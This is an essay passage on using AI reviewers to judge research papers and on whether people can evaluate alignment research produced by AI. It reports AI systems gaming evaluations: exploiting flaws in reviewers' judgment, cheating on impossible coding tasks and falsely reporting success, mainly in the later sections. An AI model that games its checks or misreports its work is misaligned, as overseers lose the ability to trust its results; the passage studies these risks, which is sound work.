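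Judging papers better also takes far less work than producing more of them. Reviewing each of 100 papers four times would take 400 reviews and give a gain of 1.9. To get the same gain with one review each, the developer would need roughly 8,000 papers and 8,000 reviews.

If reviewers made only independent errors, a reward model trained on enough data could come close to the perfect judge. Suppose instead that reviewers share a bias that accounts for a quarter of the variance in their average scores, and merit accounts for the rest. With unlimited reviewers, the gain in quality would be 2.2 standard deviations, still better than with the mean of four noisy reviews. But the chosen paper would also be about 1.25 standard deviations above average in the trait that reviewers wrongly like.

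This assumes that AI-written papers vary in that trait as much as the papers used to estimate the reviewers' bias. If the system learned to produce papers that varied three times as much in the trait but no more in merit, the gain in quality would fall to 1.25, the same as with one unreliable review. A reward model that works well on papers by people can therefore work poorly on papers from a system trained to maximize its scores.

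The bell-curve calculation may also be too optimistic about choosing the very best papers. It overestimated how often the 2021 NeurIPS committees would agree on orals and spotlights, though perhaps only by chance, and picking one output in 100 is an even more extreme selection.

### Rewards for matching scores and rewards for soundness

Several research groups have trained AI reviewers with reinforcement learning. Developers could use these reviewers to judge the work of AI research systems, so the criteria the reviewers learn matter for both kinds of system.

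The most direct approach is to reward an AI reviewer for giving the same score as people. In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave their system a higher reward the closer its rating came to the average human rating of a paper. When they used only this reward, the reviews became generic and lacked analytical depth, so they added a reward for reviews that another language model preferred to a reference review based on human ones.

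Rewarding closeness to the average also encourages cautious ratings. Before Zeng and colleagues taught the system to imitate existing reviews, its ratings collapsed to around 6 out of 10 during training. Many papers have average scores of 5 or 6, so a system that can't tell papers apart does well by always guessing a score in that range. Zeng and colleagues reduced the problem by giving papers with very high or low ratings more weight in the training data.

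*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a system that reads a paper section by section and logs claims to check and questions to resolve. Every strength or weakness in its review must cite entries in the log. The system is rewarded for closeness to the average human score and for the review's completeness, technical depth and references to specific content in the paper. The score component penalizes moderate errors lightly. On a ten-point scale, a rating of 5.5 still earns 0.83 out of 1 when the reviewers' average was 7.

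A detailed review that cites the right section can still be wrong. In an audit of ProReviewer's reviews, the cited log entries supported 98% of the points, but only 87% of those entries accurately reflected the paper. ProReviewer also found only 27% of the logical errors that researchers had planted in papers as a test, compared with 21% for the next-best system. At that rate, it would miss nearly three-quarters of such errors in a research system's work.

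Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, did not train on final ratings because reviewers often change their ratings after the authors reply, so the final number may no longer fit the original review. Their reward instead measures how closely a review matches an expert review in meaning, and checks the review's citations against the system's own search records. The citation check discourages invented references, but a valid criticism that the expert missed would earn little reward.

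*PaperCritic*, a system built by Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), moves furthest from imitating reviewers. It rewards criticisms that are sound (they rest on correct premises) and substantive (they cast real doubt on one of the paper's main claims). The reward is an F1 score that combines the share of the system's criticisms that meet both standards with the share of known good criticisms that it finds. Reviews that make one safe criticism or list every conceivable flaw therefore score low. Suppose a review makes four criticisms, three of which meet both standards, and finds two of six known good criticisms. The two shares are 75% and 33%, so the reward is 0.46.

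Experts seem to agree better on such criticisms than on overall scores. Ryu and colleagues had three experts judge 226 criticisms of seven papers. Their verdicts on which criticisms were both sound and substantive had an average pairwise correlation of 0.60, roughly twice the usual figure for two reviewers' scores of a paper. The sample is small, and the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study agreed much less about which criticisms were correct, with a kappa of 0.28. Range restriction probably explains some of the difference, because those scientists considered almost all the criticisms correct, whereas 45% of the 23,215 criticisms in Ryu and colleagues' full set failed the soundness test.

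GPT-5.4 labelled that full set, and its labels correlated at 0.62 with the experts' verdicts. This is as high as the agreement between experts, but GPT-5.4 could still have made systematic errors, which training would reinforce. GPT-5.4 also graded the main test, in which PaperCritic outperformed leading general-purpose models. Ryu and colleagues found that their training method still helped when they used a different grader.

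| System | What it earns a reward for | What the reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewRL | Matching the average score; writing a review that an AI judge prefers | A separate check of each criticism |
| ProReviewer | Matching the average score; writing a complete, detailed and specific review | Whether each criticism is correct |
| InternReviewer | Resembling an expert review; citing real sources | Good criticisms that the expert missed |
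| PaperCritic | Making sound, substantive criticisms; finding known problems | Originality, importance and clarity |

Ryu and colleagues deliberately left out how interesting and clear a paper is because they consider those judgments subjective. This is reasonable for training a reviewer, since people can judge importance themselves. Rewarding only soundness would be riskier for a system that does research, because the easiest way to ensure that a paper's evidence supports its claims is to claim very little. A score-matching reward does include importance, but only as the average reviewer sees it, and those scores barely predicted citations among accepted NeurIPS papers. A developer would probably need a separate reward for importance, but expert judgments of importance are the hardest to rely on.

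### Whether judging research is easier than producing it

Some plans for making advanced AI safe depend on people being able to judge alignment research done by AI. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Jan Leike, who then led this research at OpenAI, proposed one such plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). AI systems would produce most of the research, and people would focus on evaluating it, with AI help. Leike argues that this would save a great deal of work because evaluation is generally easier than generation.

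Leike gives several examples of things that are easier to judge than to do. Checking the solution to a mathematical puzzle is often easier than finding it, a football fan can see who is winning without being able to play, and people can compare phones that they could never build. His counterexample is nutritional supplements, which buyers can't easily test, and the market is full of poor ones.

For academic research, his evidence comes from NeurIPS. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, by his estimate, while four reviews take about 12. Yet committees agreed on 77% of decisions and, he writes, agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated as orals or spotlights. He considers this very high compared with the 70–80% agreement among people who rate answers from OpenAI's models.

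Both NeurIPS figures look much weaker after correcting for chance agreement. The 77% matches the 2021 experiment by Beygelzimer and colleagues, in which two committees choosing at random would have agreed on 65% of papers. The 94% appears to be their estimate for a conference that accepted only orals and spotlights. Almost all of that agreement is on papers that neither committee chose, and random committees would also have agreed on 94%. When one committee recommended a paper for an oral or spotlight, the other accepted it in any form only 52% of the time. The comparison with OpenAI's raters is also misleading. If the raters chose between two answers, 70–80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.40 to 0.60, higher than the committees' 0.34.

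The experiment still supports a weaker version of Leike's argument. Committees agree more than they would by chance, after spending about 1% of the time the authors spent. As he points out, agreement at chance level would have been evidence against automating alignment research, so agreement above chance should count somewhat in favour of it.

But it doesn't show that judging research is easier than producing it when both are held to the same standard. A few hours of reviewing yields a noisy opinion. To be nearly certain that a paper is right, a reviewer might have to rerun its experiments or rework its proofs, which could take almost as long as the original work. Leike limits his conclusion to writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts. The reviewers' verdict defines success at that task, so it can't be wrong.

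He also argues that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, even human researchers could never convince anyone that they had found a solution. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, identifies a weakness in this kind of argument. People judging a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may not have that assurance about an AI system, which could have learned to exploit flaws in their judgment. They would then have to rely more on the work itself.

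Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on the type of research. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives a false answer, and is easy to evaluate. Ordinary experimental science is harder to evaluate, but scientists can test one another's interpretations with new experiments. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as a theory of how a future AI system might behave, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He proposes automating experimental work first, then using it to develop and test better ways of judging conceptual work.

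AI systems have made progress on the type of research that is easiest to evaluate. On its Alignment Science blog in 2026, the AI company Anthropic described AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception. These methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers on safety benchmarks, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when a benchmark can measure success, but weak evidence that it can do research that only experts can judge.

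Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make the most detailed case for caution in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that automated research could lead people to deploy a dangerous system even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human researcher would make them. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can catch many such failures now, but this may get harder as the work becomes more complex.

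Their argument also covers combining studies. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the only possible error is an assumption they all share, the chance is one in five. Studies by copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, and reviewers with the same training may not notice. In most sciences, later results would eventually expose the error, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe first.

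In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable, though he acknowledges that some early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests. In a 2022 essay, he warned that work designed to fool an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work, and that any measure of research quality eventually fails if developers optimise for it too hard. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon such measures would fail and whether people would notice in time.

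The agreement data support Leike's view that quick expert judgments contain useful information, but also the sceptics' view that a single judgment contains little, especially about the best work. They can't settle the dispute about optimisation, because the researchers who submitted to NeurIPS wanted to impress reviewers but had not practised on millions of simulated reviews. Two committees would also agree about a convincing paper if neither could see its error. None of the consistency experiments looked separately at conceptual alignment research, where Carlsmith expects human judgment to be weakest.

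Tests with known answers would be more informative because they would measure whether judges are right instead of whether they agree. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and checking whether people can find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. They also suggest giving non-experts problems that researchers have already solved but that the AI system hasn't seen, then measuring how often the non-experts reach the right answer with its help. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones a future research system would make.
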